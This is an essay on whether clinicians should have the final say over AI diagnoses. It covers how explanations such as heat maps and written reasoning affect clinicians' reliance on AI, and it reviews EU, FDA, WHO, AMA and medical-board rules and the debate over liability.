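# Clinicians' Final Say over AI Diagnoses, and How Explanations Affect Their Agreement

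## AI diagnostic advice and the explanations that come with it

AI diagnostic support is software that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a written history, and suggests a diagnosis to a clinician. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

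MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for infectious diseases, followed if-then rules written by people and could display the rules behind a suggestion. *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes such rule-based systems as transparent but brittle and narrow in scope. Machine learning greatly improved accuracy but lost this transparency. A modern network computes its output using millions of numerical weights learned from past cases, and nobody can read those weights as reasons. Developers therefore often attach an explanation, which is anything the software displays beside its recommendation to account for it, such as a coloured map, a set of similar cases or a paragraph of text. Most rules and professional bodies also require that a clinician have the final say, meaning the authority to decide which diagnosis the hospital acts on.

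### A breathless patient

A 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department, short of breath since the morning. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis*, a Swedish study of 10,315 emergency visits for breathlessness, describes it as one of the most common and deadly complaints in emergency medicine, and one that doctors frequently misdiagnose. Three prominent causes are pneumonia, an infection of the lung; heart failure, which lets fluid back up into the lungs; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that can suddenly worsen. Their treatments differ, so a wrong diagnosis at best delays the right treatment. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians judged how likely each of these three diagnoses was to explain a patient's acute respiratory failure, with AI predictions to help them. AHRQ (2024), the US government's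 agency for healthcare quality, summarised the experiment.

A woman has a chest X-ray. The hospital's AI reports "pneumonia, 80%" and overlays a heat map with a red patch on the lower right lung. Things can go wrong at four points between her arrival and her treatment.

It starts with the data. The X-ray may be blurred because she could not hold her breath, and the software receives only the image. It has no access to her swollen ankles or to the heart tablets she stopped taking last week. Nor does the image settle the matter by itself. A patchy white area in the lung can indicate pneumonia, but also many other things, as the researcher John Zech notes in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*

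The network then turns the pixels into a score for each possible finding, and the software flags a finding when its score passes a threshold. Both the network's weights and the threshold come from past images, often from another hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false, depending on the network and the site. At Stanford, one network caught under 1% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at its home hospital. It could still rank X-rays with oedema above those without it, so the problem was that the threshold didn't suit the new hospital. These were research models, not commercial products, but if the woman in the emergency department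 has heart failure, a network with this weakness would leave the fluid in her lungs unreported.

Next, the software displays the result by converting a score into a percentage and drawing the map. Either the percentage or the map can mislead, even when the finding is correct. Finally, the doctor considers the output together with the patient's history, examination and blood tests, and makes a decision, in which she may accept a wrong diagnosis or reject a correct one.

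### What the 80% means

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Doctors usually split it into two measures, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Both are measured over many patients, whereas confidence is the number the system attaches to a single output, here 80%.

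A diagnostic system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the patients it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80 in 100 have it. Software that is right in 80% of cases but always reports 99% confidence is fairly accurate but badly calibrated. Even perfect calibration doesn't make software useful. If 30% of a department's breathless patients have pneumonia, software that gives each of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help clinicians tell which patients have it.

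Calibration also depends on where the software is used. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 300 of every 1,000 breathless patients have pneumonia. It flags 270 of the 300, along with 70 of the other 700, so 79% of its flags are right. In a clinic where only 50 in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same software flags 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, so only 32% of its flags are right. This is one reason Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that high accuracy on past data does not establish that a system is useful for diagnosis. They say its usefulness also depends on the disease's prevalence, the threshold, the calibration and the consequences of each kind of error.

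A network's confidence still gives some indication of whether its flags are correct. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of one network's flags in Hanoi that scored furthest above the threshold, the share that were false fell from 57% to 42%, so many of the confident flags were still wrong.

### Three grades of system

Products differ in how much of this process a person controls. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) apply a scheme with three grades (conventional, integrative and fully autonomous) to diagnosis.

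A conventional system takes in patient data and gives the clinician something to consider. Kempt and colleagues give modest examples, such as a chatbot that guides a patient through their medical history. Software that marks abnormalities on an X-ray for a doctor to inspect also fits the description. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a recent program that detects and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other chest abnormalities.

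An integrative system does more of the cognitive work than a conventional one. It may gather evidence, form a first assessment and write the result into the record, but the clinician still makes the decision. *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026) describes one example, a breast ultrasound tool that finds lesions, characterises them and produces the report. The line between the two grades is not sharp. Kempt and colleagues count a diagnostic recommender as integrative if it largely runs on its own, so the AI in the breathless woman's case could belong to either grade. It is conventional if the doctor opens it when she wants another opinion, and integrative if it processes every X-ray and files "pneumonia" in the record before the doctor reaches the bedside, so that she starts from its answer.

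The output of a fully autonomous system takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. Kempt and colleagues imagined one that gathers the evidence, makes the diagnosis and recommends the treatment, and they set it aside as too speculative. Narrower autonomous products exist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of a system that detects diabetic eye disease with no specialist checking the images; its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* announced European certification for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormality. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara gained a European certificate for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one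 radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms, and the certificate does not cover women with symptoms.

The autonomy is narrow in practice too. In a Danish test covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, radiologists judged 429 chest X-rays to be normal. ChestLink classed 120 of those as normal with high confidence, which was 7.8% of all the examinations. The breathless woman's X-ray, with its white patch, should go to a radiologist under any such scheme. None of these products chooses between pneumonia and heart failure in a sick patient, so a clinician still makes that choice with advice from AI.

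### What the clinician sees

The advice can come in several formats. Across these formats, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) distinguishes models that are open by design from those explained post hoc. With an open model, such as a decision tree or a short set of rules, a reader can follow the same steps the computer took. For a model too complex to follow, developers add a separate method that produces an approximate explanation of an individual output. Most explanations of deep networks are post hoc.

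The simplest display is a bare prediction, with or without a confidence figure. The software needs only the network's final score, which a standard formula converts to a percentage. A doctor can see how high the network scored pneumonia, but not why. Hildt gives the example of software in Copenhagen that processed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, the alerts did not significantly raise the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, apparently because the dispatchers tended to disregard them. Hildt suggests that the missing explanation may have been a cause, but so may poor training or the many false alerts, and nobody has studied which it was.

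A heat map adds a location. *CheXNet* (2017), an early pneumonia detector, shows how software can make one. The last image-processing layer of the network yields a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each with high values where some visual pattern occurs. For each disease $c$ the network has learned a weight $w_{c,k}$ for each feature map $f_k$. The heat map is the weighted sum

$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k,$$

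which the software enlarges to the size of the X-ray and lays on top. Grad-CAM, a widely used successor, works with more kinds of network, since it derives the weights from how much the disease score would change if the values in each feature map changed. It also sets negative values to zero, so any region that counted against pneumonia simply vanishes from the picture.

In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), the software stretches a map of 7 by 7 cells to 224 by 224 pixels. The smooth red patch on the woman's lung would thus be based on a handful of numbers, and its neat outline would come from the stretching. Chapagai and colleagues tested how well such maps locate findings that radiologists had also marked. The peak of the map fell inside the diseased area at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

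Even a well-placed heat map shows which area influenced the diagnosis, but not why. Red over the lower right lung fits pneumonia, but it would also fit fluid or a tumour in the same spot. In networks built like CheXNet, the map doesn't independently support the disease score, because the score is just the average of the map's values plus a constant, as Chapagai and colleagues point out. A map can expose a gross fault in a model. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, for example, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a map can also highlight background or imaging artefacts because of the method used to produce it, a pitfall that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists for Grad-CAM. Maps may also give no warning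 of a missed cancer. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) found no relevant activation on the maps for cancers that a network had confidently classified as normal.

Other methods, such as LIME, produce similar pictures. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the network on inputs close to one case, then displays the regions that are important in the simple model. Hildt describes a study that applied LIME to three networks for staging Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three were over 82% accurate, and LIME marked partly different brain regions for each.

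Similar past cases are a more familiar kind of evidence to a doctor. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* distinguishes these example-based explanations from textual ones and from those that point to features of the input. Typically, the software reduces each X-ray to a list of numbers, searches an archive for the most similar lists and displays those images with their confirmed diagnoses. The doctor can compare them with the woman's X-ray by eye, but cannot tell which similarity the software found. Two images may have similar lists because both show pneumonia or because both came from the same portable machine. An archive with few cases of heart failure will also seldom return one.

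A ranked list of diagnoses with reasons lets clinicians see the alternatives. The Swedish system for breathless patients sorts each visit into heart failure, COPD, pneumonia or "other", and shows the clinician which items from the patient's record most influenced the result. These can include information that an X-ray doesn't show, such as the patient's heart tablets. But the ranking gives little indication of how much more likely the first diagnosis is than the second, and clinicians can easily forget a disease that isn't listed. Ranked lists also complicate claims about accuracy. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* tested four current AI systems and scored them both on whether heart failure came first and on whether it appeared in the top three. A system can score well on the top-three measure and still leave the doctor with a difficult choice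 among the listed diagnoses.

Another format is written reasoning from a language model, which generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far. Given the woman's notes, it might write that fever and a one-sided shadow favour pneumonia, and that a normal heart size makes heart failure less likely. This is the richest format, and parts of it are easy to check, such as whether she has a fever. But the explanation is more output from the same model, not a log of its computation, so it may be plausible without accurately describing what produced the diagnosis. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent answers can leave out critical alternatives, build on a false premise in the question, or convey unjustified certainty.

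### From advice to decision

Reliance means following the AI's advice when making a decision. It differs from trust, which people report in questionnaires and which may not match what they do. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the doctor prescribes antibiotics for the woman's heart failure because the screen showed a diagnosis of pneumonia. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as the Copenhagen dispatcher did by ignoring a correct alert.

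One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect evidence against it. The term dates from the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots work with automated cockpit aids. The aviation research distinguished two errors. In an error of commission, a pilot follows a wrong instruction although other instruments contradict it. In an error of omission, a pilot misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm. Doctors in the emergency department can make both errors. They might treat a patient for pneumonia on the AI's advice despite evidence against it in the blood tests, or overlook fluid in the lungs because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez lists automation bias first among four ways in which reliance on AI may harm diagnosis.

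One question is whether a clinician should have the final say over an AI's diagnosis, and why. Another is how an explanation can lead a clinician to accept wrong advice, or reject right advice, without good reason. The two are linked because the final say protects the patient from the AI's errors only if the clinician's agreement depends on whether the advice is right. If the woman's doctor would have signed off on "pneumonia" with any red patch, her signature gives no more reason to trust the diagnosis than the 80% already did.

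## What it means for a clinician to have the final say

A clinician has the final say, or final decision authority, when they are entitled to decide which diagnosis the hospital acts on, including by rejecting the AI's recommendation. Suppose a woman is short of breath and the software gives pneumonia a probability of 80%. If her doctor has the final say and diagnoses heart failure, the hospital treats her for heart failure.

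Having the final say means more than having a veto. A doctor with only a veto could strike out "pneumonia" but could not enter "heart failure" instead, and could do nothing for a patient whose X-ray the software had classified as normal. The final say also differs from a second reading, which adds an opinion but may not settle the question. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a CT scan that a physician judged normal and an AI system marked as abnormal. Somebody still has to decide which of the two readings to act on.

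Monitoring is oversight of the system across many patients. An engineer who sees false alarms double after an update can switch the software off without diagnosing anyone. Responsibility (having to answer for a mistake) and liability (having to pay for it) can fall on people or companies that had no say in the case, such as a head of department or the manufacturer.

A doctor who has the final say still needs reasons for her decisions. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the medical ethics institute at Tübingen, argues that doctors have discretion only because it serves their patients, and only as far as it does. On this view, a doctor has no right to ignore a tool that leads to better decisions for her patients, but she may reject a recommendation if she can argue that it is wrong for a particular patient.

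### Formal and effective authority

A clinician has formal authority when a law, a hospital policy or a job description gives her the final say. She has effective authority when she is able to decide against the AI and would do so if she had reason to. The Tübingen essay lists three conditions for real autonomy: sufficient information, competence and a setting in which the doctor can deviate voluntarily. It groups shortage of time and fear of punishment together as threats to voluntariness, but they are better treated separately because a hospital can fix one without fixing the other. The four conditions are then sufficient information, competence, enough time and freedom from fear of punishment.

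The clinician needs time to examine the case as well as the AI's output, and how much time depends on the patient. A radiologist may need only seconds for a plainly normal X-ray, but the breathless woman's doctor has to listen to her chest, read her blood results and find out about the heart tablets.

She also needs evidence about both the patient and the software. A doctor who can see only the AI's report and its heat map can't check the diagnosis against anything. According to the essay, she needs enough information to judge how good the recommendation is for this patient, including whether the training data covered similar patients. She doesn't need to understand how every recommendation came about, since medicine has long accepted treatments on proof that they work.

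Competence likewise has two parts, skill in diagnosis and skill with the tool. A junior doctor who can't read a chest X-ray has little basis for judging an AI output of "pneumonia, 80%". Skill with the tool, according to a list the essay borrows, includes knowing its sensitivity, knowing how image quality affects its accuracy and monitoring its outputs over time.

Finally, the clinician must be free to override the AI without penalty. The essay warns that without legal safeguards, fear of the consequences of deviating could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands". Clinicians also face subtler pressures to agree. Someone who disagrees with an AI often has to produce far more and better evidence than went into its output, and doctors in interview studies worried that others would question their judgment when it differed from the AI's.

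All four conditions come in degrees, and together they make an independent decision possible but don't guarantee one. A doctor with plenty of time, the full record, long experience and a tolerant employer may still approve any diagnosis the AI gives. She fails the other half of the definition because she wouldn't decide differently even if she had reason to.

### Four cases

A doctor who signs 200 AI reports an hour has complete formal authority, since no report takes effect without her signature and she may change any of them. But she has an average of 18 seconds for each. If she spends five minutes on each of four reports that look odd, she has about 12 seconds for each of the other 196. She has effective authority over those four and, at best, over any others she can judge at a glance. Across all 200, she works more like a monitor. She might well notice if the software reported pneumonia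 in every patient that afternoon, but she would probably miss one wrong report among 200 plausible ones.

When a doctor must give written reasons to override the software, it is less clear whether she has the final say. If any clinical reason will do and the override takes effect at once, she keeps the final say, and her reasons may help the hospital learn where the software fails. If a manager must approve the reasons first, the manager has the final say and the doctor can only object. In a common case between these two, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes two minutes of typing, a tired doctor has a motive to agree that has nothing to do with the patient. The hospital could remove that motive by requiring a line of reasoning either way.

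A clinician can have the final say over an AI's positive results but not its negative ones. This happens when a doctor sees only the cases the AI has flagged, even if she has ample time and every other condition in her favour. In the earlier example of 1,000 breathless patients, the software flags 340, and the doctor can correct all 70 false alarms. She never sees the other 660, 30 of whom have pneumonia, so the software's "no pneumonia" is final for all 660. The same product is therefore a decision support system for some patients and an autonomous one for others. A hospital that describes it to patients only as "doctor-supervised" leaves out the cases no doctor reviews.

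When a screening system issues results that no doctor reviews, no clinician has the final say over them, formally or effectively. People still control the system, since a screening programme chooses the software, decides which patients it may assess, may set its threshold and can withdraw it. But these are policy decisions, made before anyone knows which patients will get wrong results.

### Diagnoses that no clinician reviews

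Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, is the best-known example. The 900-person trial of autonomous screening described earlier tested IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist or return for another test in a year.

After a positive result, a specialist examines the patient and can overturn it, so a clinician regains the final say before any treatment. But a patient with a negative result goes home. At the trial's sensitivity of 87.2%, about 13 in every 100 people with the disease would get a negative result, and no doctor would have a reason to look at their images until their next test or until their sight got worse.

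With the European products ChestLink and Vara's mammogram software, radiologists give up the final say only on normal results and still decide every doubtful or abnormal case. This makes commercial and clinical sense because normal images make up much of the work in screening and rarely need a radiologist's skill. But no radiologist reviews the images the software classifies as normal, so any mistakes it makes on them are missed diseases.

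Proposals for wider autonomy have also appeared in 2026. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and co-authors predicted, in an August opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, that superior autonomous AI would probably be ready for some medical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030. In the same week, the FDA considered, in a discussion paper, assessing medical devices based on generative AI much as physicians are assessed. Owens also describes Utah as poised to see autonomous AI care take off without a real regulatory framework, though the project there concerns drug prescriptions, not diagnosis.

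### What the rules grant

The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

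This is a strong power to override, but it does not require a clinician to approve each diagnosis. Article 14 does require human confirmation for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article has no such requirement for diagnosis, and it scales oversight to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. On the wording alone, software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist could comply if someone can supervise it, reverse its reports and stop it.

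Article 14 also does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set 2 August 2028 as the date when the requirements begin to apply to AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this is a year later than planned, and that the Commission may limit particular requirements where medical device law already imposes equivalent ones. Systems on the market before that date are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the breathless woman's hospital bought its software this year, Article 14 might never apply to it.

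The World Health Organization comes closest to stating outright that clinicians should have the final say. The first of its six principles for AI in health, protecting human autonomy, is that "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (WHO, 2021, as quoted by ICTworks, a website on technology and development). The principle is not binding, but the WHO hopes that governments, companies and others will build on it. It also doesn't specify which humans should be in control, or whether controlling a health system means deciding every case. For example, a health ministry that approves an autonomous screening programme and can end it has some control, even though no clinician decides each case.

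The WHO followed this with *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in both text and images. CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports the WHO's warning that automation bias may lead health professionals and patients to overlook errors or delegate improperly. Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI* reports that, in a 2026 discussion paper, the WHO says AI should augment human judgment, not automate it. That paper is about the evidence behind health policy, so it doesn't settle who should diagnose a patient.

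In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework that lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians. One is clinical judgment, under which physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and for "making decisions that reflect each patient's unique circumstances". They should also intervene when technology fails an individual patient. But the framework doesn't require a physician to settle each diagnosis. It gives physicians a central part in defining "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that it may not be essential everywhere.

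The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, was blunter, telling Owens in an interview that "physicians have to be in the loop". Being in the loop is a looser idea than having the final say, since even the doctor with 200 reports an hour is in the loop. Whyte also doubted that simply performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine, and a supporter of autonomous eye screening could agree.

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let that professional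 independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

The woman's X-ray software analyses an image, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its results. A program that suggested diagnoses from her symptoms, vital signs and blood results could qualify for the exemption if her doctor were meant to review, revise and finalise its list. The guidance makes independent review a condition for avoiding device regulation, so it does not give clinicians the final say over AI in general. A product that fails this condition can still reach the market as a device, as IDx-DR did with no clinician reviewing its results.

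### Which conditions the rules secure

The FDA guidance is the most specific about access to evidence. It recommends that developers meet the independent-review condition by stating the intended patients and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they built and validated the software. The description should include the results of clinical studies and enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients. The output should also point out missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. Such information about the software could have alerted a doctor at Stanford that the network, which missed nearly all the oedema there, came from a different hospital. The EU has the same aim but gives less detail, requiring that overseers can understand a system's limits and interpret its output. Neither the guidance nor the EU requirement guarantees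 that a hospital will let the clinician see the rest of the patient's record.

The FDA is also the only one of these bodies whose test accounts for time pressure. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the independent-review condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. It doesn't intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event for a doctor to consider, but it does regulate the same software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. A diagnostic program for acutely breathless patients would probably be regulated too.

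But regulating software as a device does not give the doctor more time. The test also depends on what the developer intends. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training". If a hospital then gives her 18 seconds per case, that does not change the software's intended use. Article 14 sets no minimum review time. The AMA's companion document, *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, lists administrative burden and staff shortages among the things that keep physicians from working at the level of their training, but sets no staffing level or caseload limit.

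The EU does more for competence. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This comes nearer to effective authority than anything in Article 14, because it puts a duty on the hospital as well as the manufacturer. However, paperwork can appear to satisfy it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies preparing for the Act tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who has formal authority, but not whether that person has ever overridden the system or could. The July 2026 regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so that organisations must now support its development among their staff rather than ensure it.

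Freedom from penalty gets the least attention. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override the output, and Article 26 requires that she have authority and support, but neither explicitly protects her from an employer who penalizes her for overriding it. A hospital could give its doctors every power in Article 14 and still rank them by how often they depart from the software. The FDA guidance covers software, not employment. The AMA framework holds physicians accountable for their judgment but doesn't address what should happen to one who rejects advice that proves correct.

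## The arguments from responsibility and from the patient's values

The simplest argument for giving clinicians the final say, that they diagnose better than software, weakens as software improves. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians reviewed 302 of those cases and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 15.9%. Two other arguments don't depend on whether clinicians are more accurate: that somebody must answer to the patient for a diagnosis, and that the right decision depends on what matters to her.

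### Somebody must answer for a diagnosis

If a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, somebody should have to answer to her for it. An AI can't, so a person must, and the clinician who treats her is the obvious candidate. But it is unfair to make people answer for things they don't control. The clinician should therefore control the diagnosis, which means having the final say.

Physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defended a version of this argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI already matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they see the doctor's lasting role as accountability, which they describe as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision.

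The argument starts from the limits of trials and guidelines, which reflect the patients researchers studied. Many real patients have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that no trial measured. A good doctor therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone has to take responsibility for that decision. Parsons and Rodman add that a doctor who will be held responsible for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things go badly.

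This reasoning supports control over treatment more than control over diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman apply it to management, the choice of tests, treatments and follow-up, and they expect AI to take on more of the diagnosing. If an AI correctly finds heart failure in the breathless woman, her doctor still has to decide whether to admit her or send her home with tablets, perhaps to a husband who depends on her. But doctors can't fully separate diagnosis from management. A doctor who starts antibiotics and orders no more tests is acting on a diagnosis of pneumonia, and if she has to answer for the antibiotics, she has to answer for the diagnosis too.

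Parsons and Rodman also say that ownership of a decision is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. The doctor who signs 200 AI reports an hour has a stake in all of them but can reason about only a few. Patients can blame her for the others because she signed them, but they get little of the accountability that Parsons and Rodman have in mind.

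### Who else could answer

KevinMD's opinion article *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) concludes that accountability passes to whoever clicks "sign", because an AI "cannot hold a license, carry malpractice insurance, or testify in court". Some of these limits are legal conventions that a legislature could change. The AMA opposes one such change, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces a new policy that AI cannot be a licensed physician. A licence would arguably make little difference, because software has no career or savings to lose.

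Companies and hospitals can also answer to a patient, so it doesn't follow that the clinician must. Answering to a patient can mean explaining what happened, compensating her or accepting a penalty. A manufacturer can pay damages and lose the right to sell its product. It may also explain a fault better than the doctor could, since it can study the software's results in many patients. A hospital can explain why it bought the software and how much time it gave doctors to check the results. An insurer can pay, though it has little to explain. Unlike them, the doctor is well placed to tell the breathless woman why she was treated for pneumonia. But the doctor could explain the diagnosis without having had the final say over it, just as a family doctor explains a laboratory result she had no power to change.

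Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that developers should share moral responsibility with clinicians. They distinguish a duty to take care of someone from accountability for having failed to do so. A developer that builds software to influence patients' care takes on the duty, they say, even though it never meets the patients. They hold a party accountable if it was free to act otherwise and the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

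Developers meet both conditions. Nobody forces them to sell diagnostic software, and they can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, though not in which cases, and that clinicians will sometimes accept its errors. The clinician may be less free than the developer. Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor whose hospital has bought a system on the advice of a national body. The hospital and the doctor's insurer expect the doctor to use it, and the patient has asked for it.

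Smith and colleagues give two reasons why it matters who is liable, even if the patient receives compensation either way. First, a lawsuit harms a doctor professionally and personally, even though a hospital or its insurer usually pays on her behalf. Second, a developer that never has to pay for its errors has little incentive to make its product safer than profit requires.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death lawsuit over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The responsibility argument gives clinicians the final say because they have to answer for the diagnosis, but in this case doctors had to answer for it because a contract gave them the final say. The case may not be typical, however. Martin Hilbert, a professor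 at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do.

### Blame without control

Fairness requires that blame for a diagnosis go with control over it, but the clinician need not have both. A hospital could give her real control, or lawmakers could stop holding her liable. It is unfair to give her formal authority and all of the blame but little effective authority.

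Smith and colleagues use M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a clinician with a nominal final say absorbs the blame for an AI's errors and so protects the company that built it. In the dilemma they describe, a hospital adopts a system because it can find things that clinicians can't, then relies on clinicians to notice when it is wrong. A clinician is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a correct one, yet she has no way to tell which outputs are wrong. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* covers a *JAMA Health Forum* brief that describes the same "no-win" position.

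The dilemma is real, but how serious it is depends on what else the clinician can check. Smith and colleagues discuss a research system, never used on patients, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was true in its data only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who followed the system might have sent such patients home. She could have caught the error without understanding the software, since doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Even so, Smith and colleagues think that a doctor on a crowded winter ward might miss it, and that she and the developer could then share the responsibility.

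A radiologist who has only the image the AI analysed is in a worse position, particularly if the AI detects patterns too faint for her to see. It would be harsh to blame her for accepting an error she could not have detected, but fair to blame her for accepting an obvious one.

How much we blame clinicians should depend on how much control they have. The doctor with 200 reports an hour should answer for the few she examined closely. For most of the rest, the hospital that gave her 18 seconds per case is more responsible than she is. The responsibility argument therefore supports giving clinicians the time and evidence to judge or, failing that, blaming them less, but it doesn't support giving them a final say they can't exercise in practice.

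### The medical boards and the proposals to share liability

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. Their federation, the FSMB, holds in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any resulting harm. The degree of accountability rises as the tool's functions come closer to practising medicine.

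The boards expect a doctor to have reasons whether or not she agrees with the AI. If she rejects its recommendation, she should record why and be ready to defend her decision if the patient does badly. If she follows it without a rationale of her own, she may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". This standard is stricter than a court's, since a court would normally have no case to hear unless the patient was harmed.

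The federation does not want to ban systems too complex for anyone to understand. A doctor who uses one need not explain its output step by step, but she should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached it. It is doubtful that she can, since if she looks at a red patch on a heat map and says that the network recognised pneumonia, her interpretation may be reasonable and still be wrong. The boards' other demand, that she explain why following the output meets the standard of care, is easier to satisfy because she can cite the patient's symptoms and the system's record.

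Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reads the position as leaving the onus on doctors even when the hospital supplies the AI. That is fair, but the boards have authority only over doctors, so their position doesn't imply that developers and hospitals are blameless. In its report, the FSMB also says that hospitals should train doctors in the tools they select, show them performance reports and regularly review whether the tools work. The position offers little guidance for cases where no physician is involved. FSMB (2026) has since set up a workgroup to draft guidance for the boards, especially on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

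The AMA wants to move some of the liability away from doctors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which vendors can use to pass the cost of claims on to their customers. According to Bettelheim, the AMA called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA says that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors.

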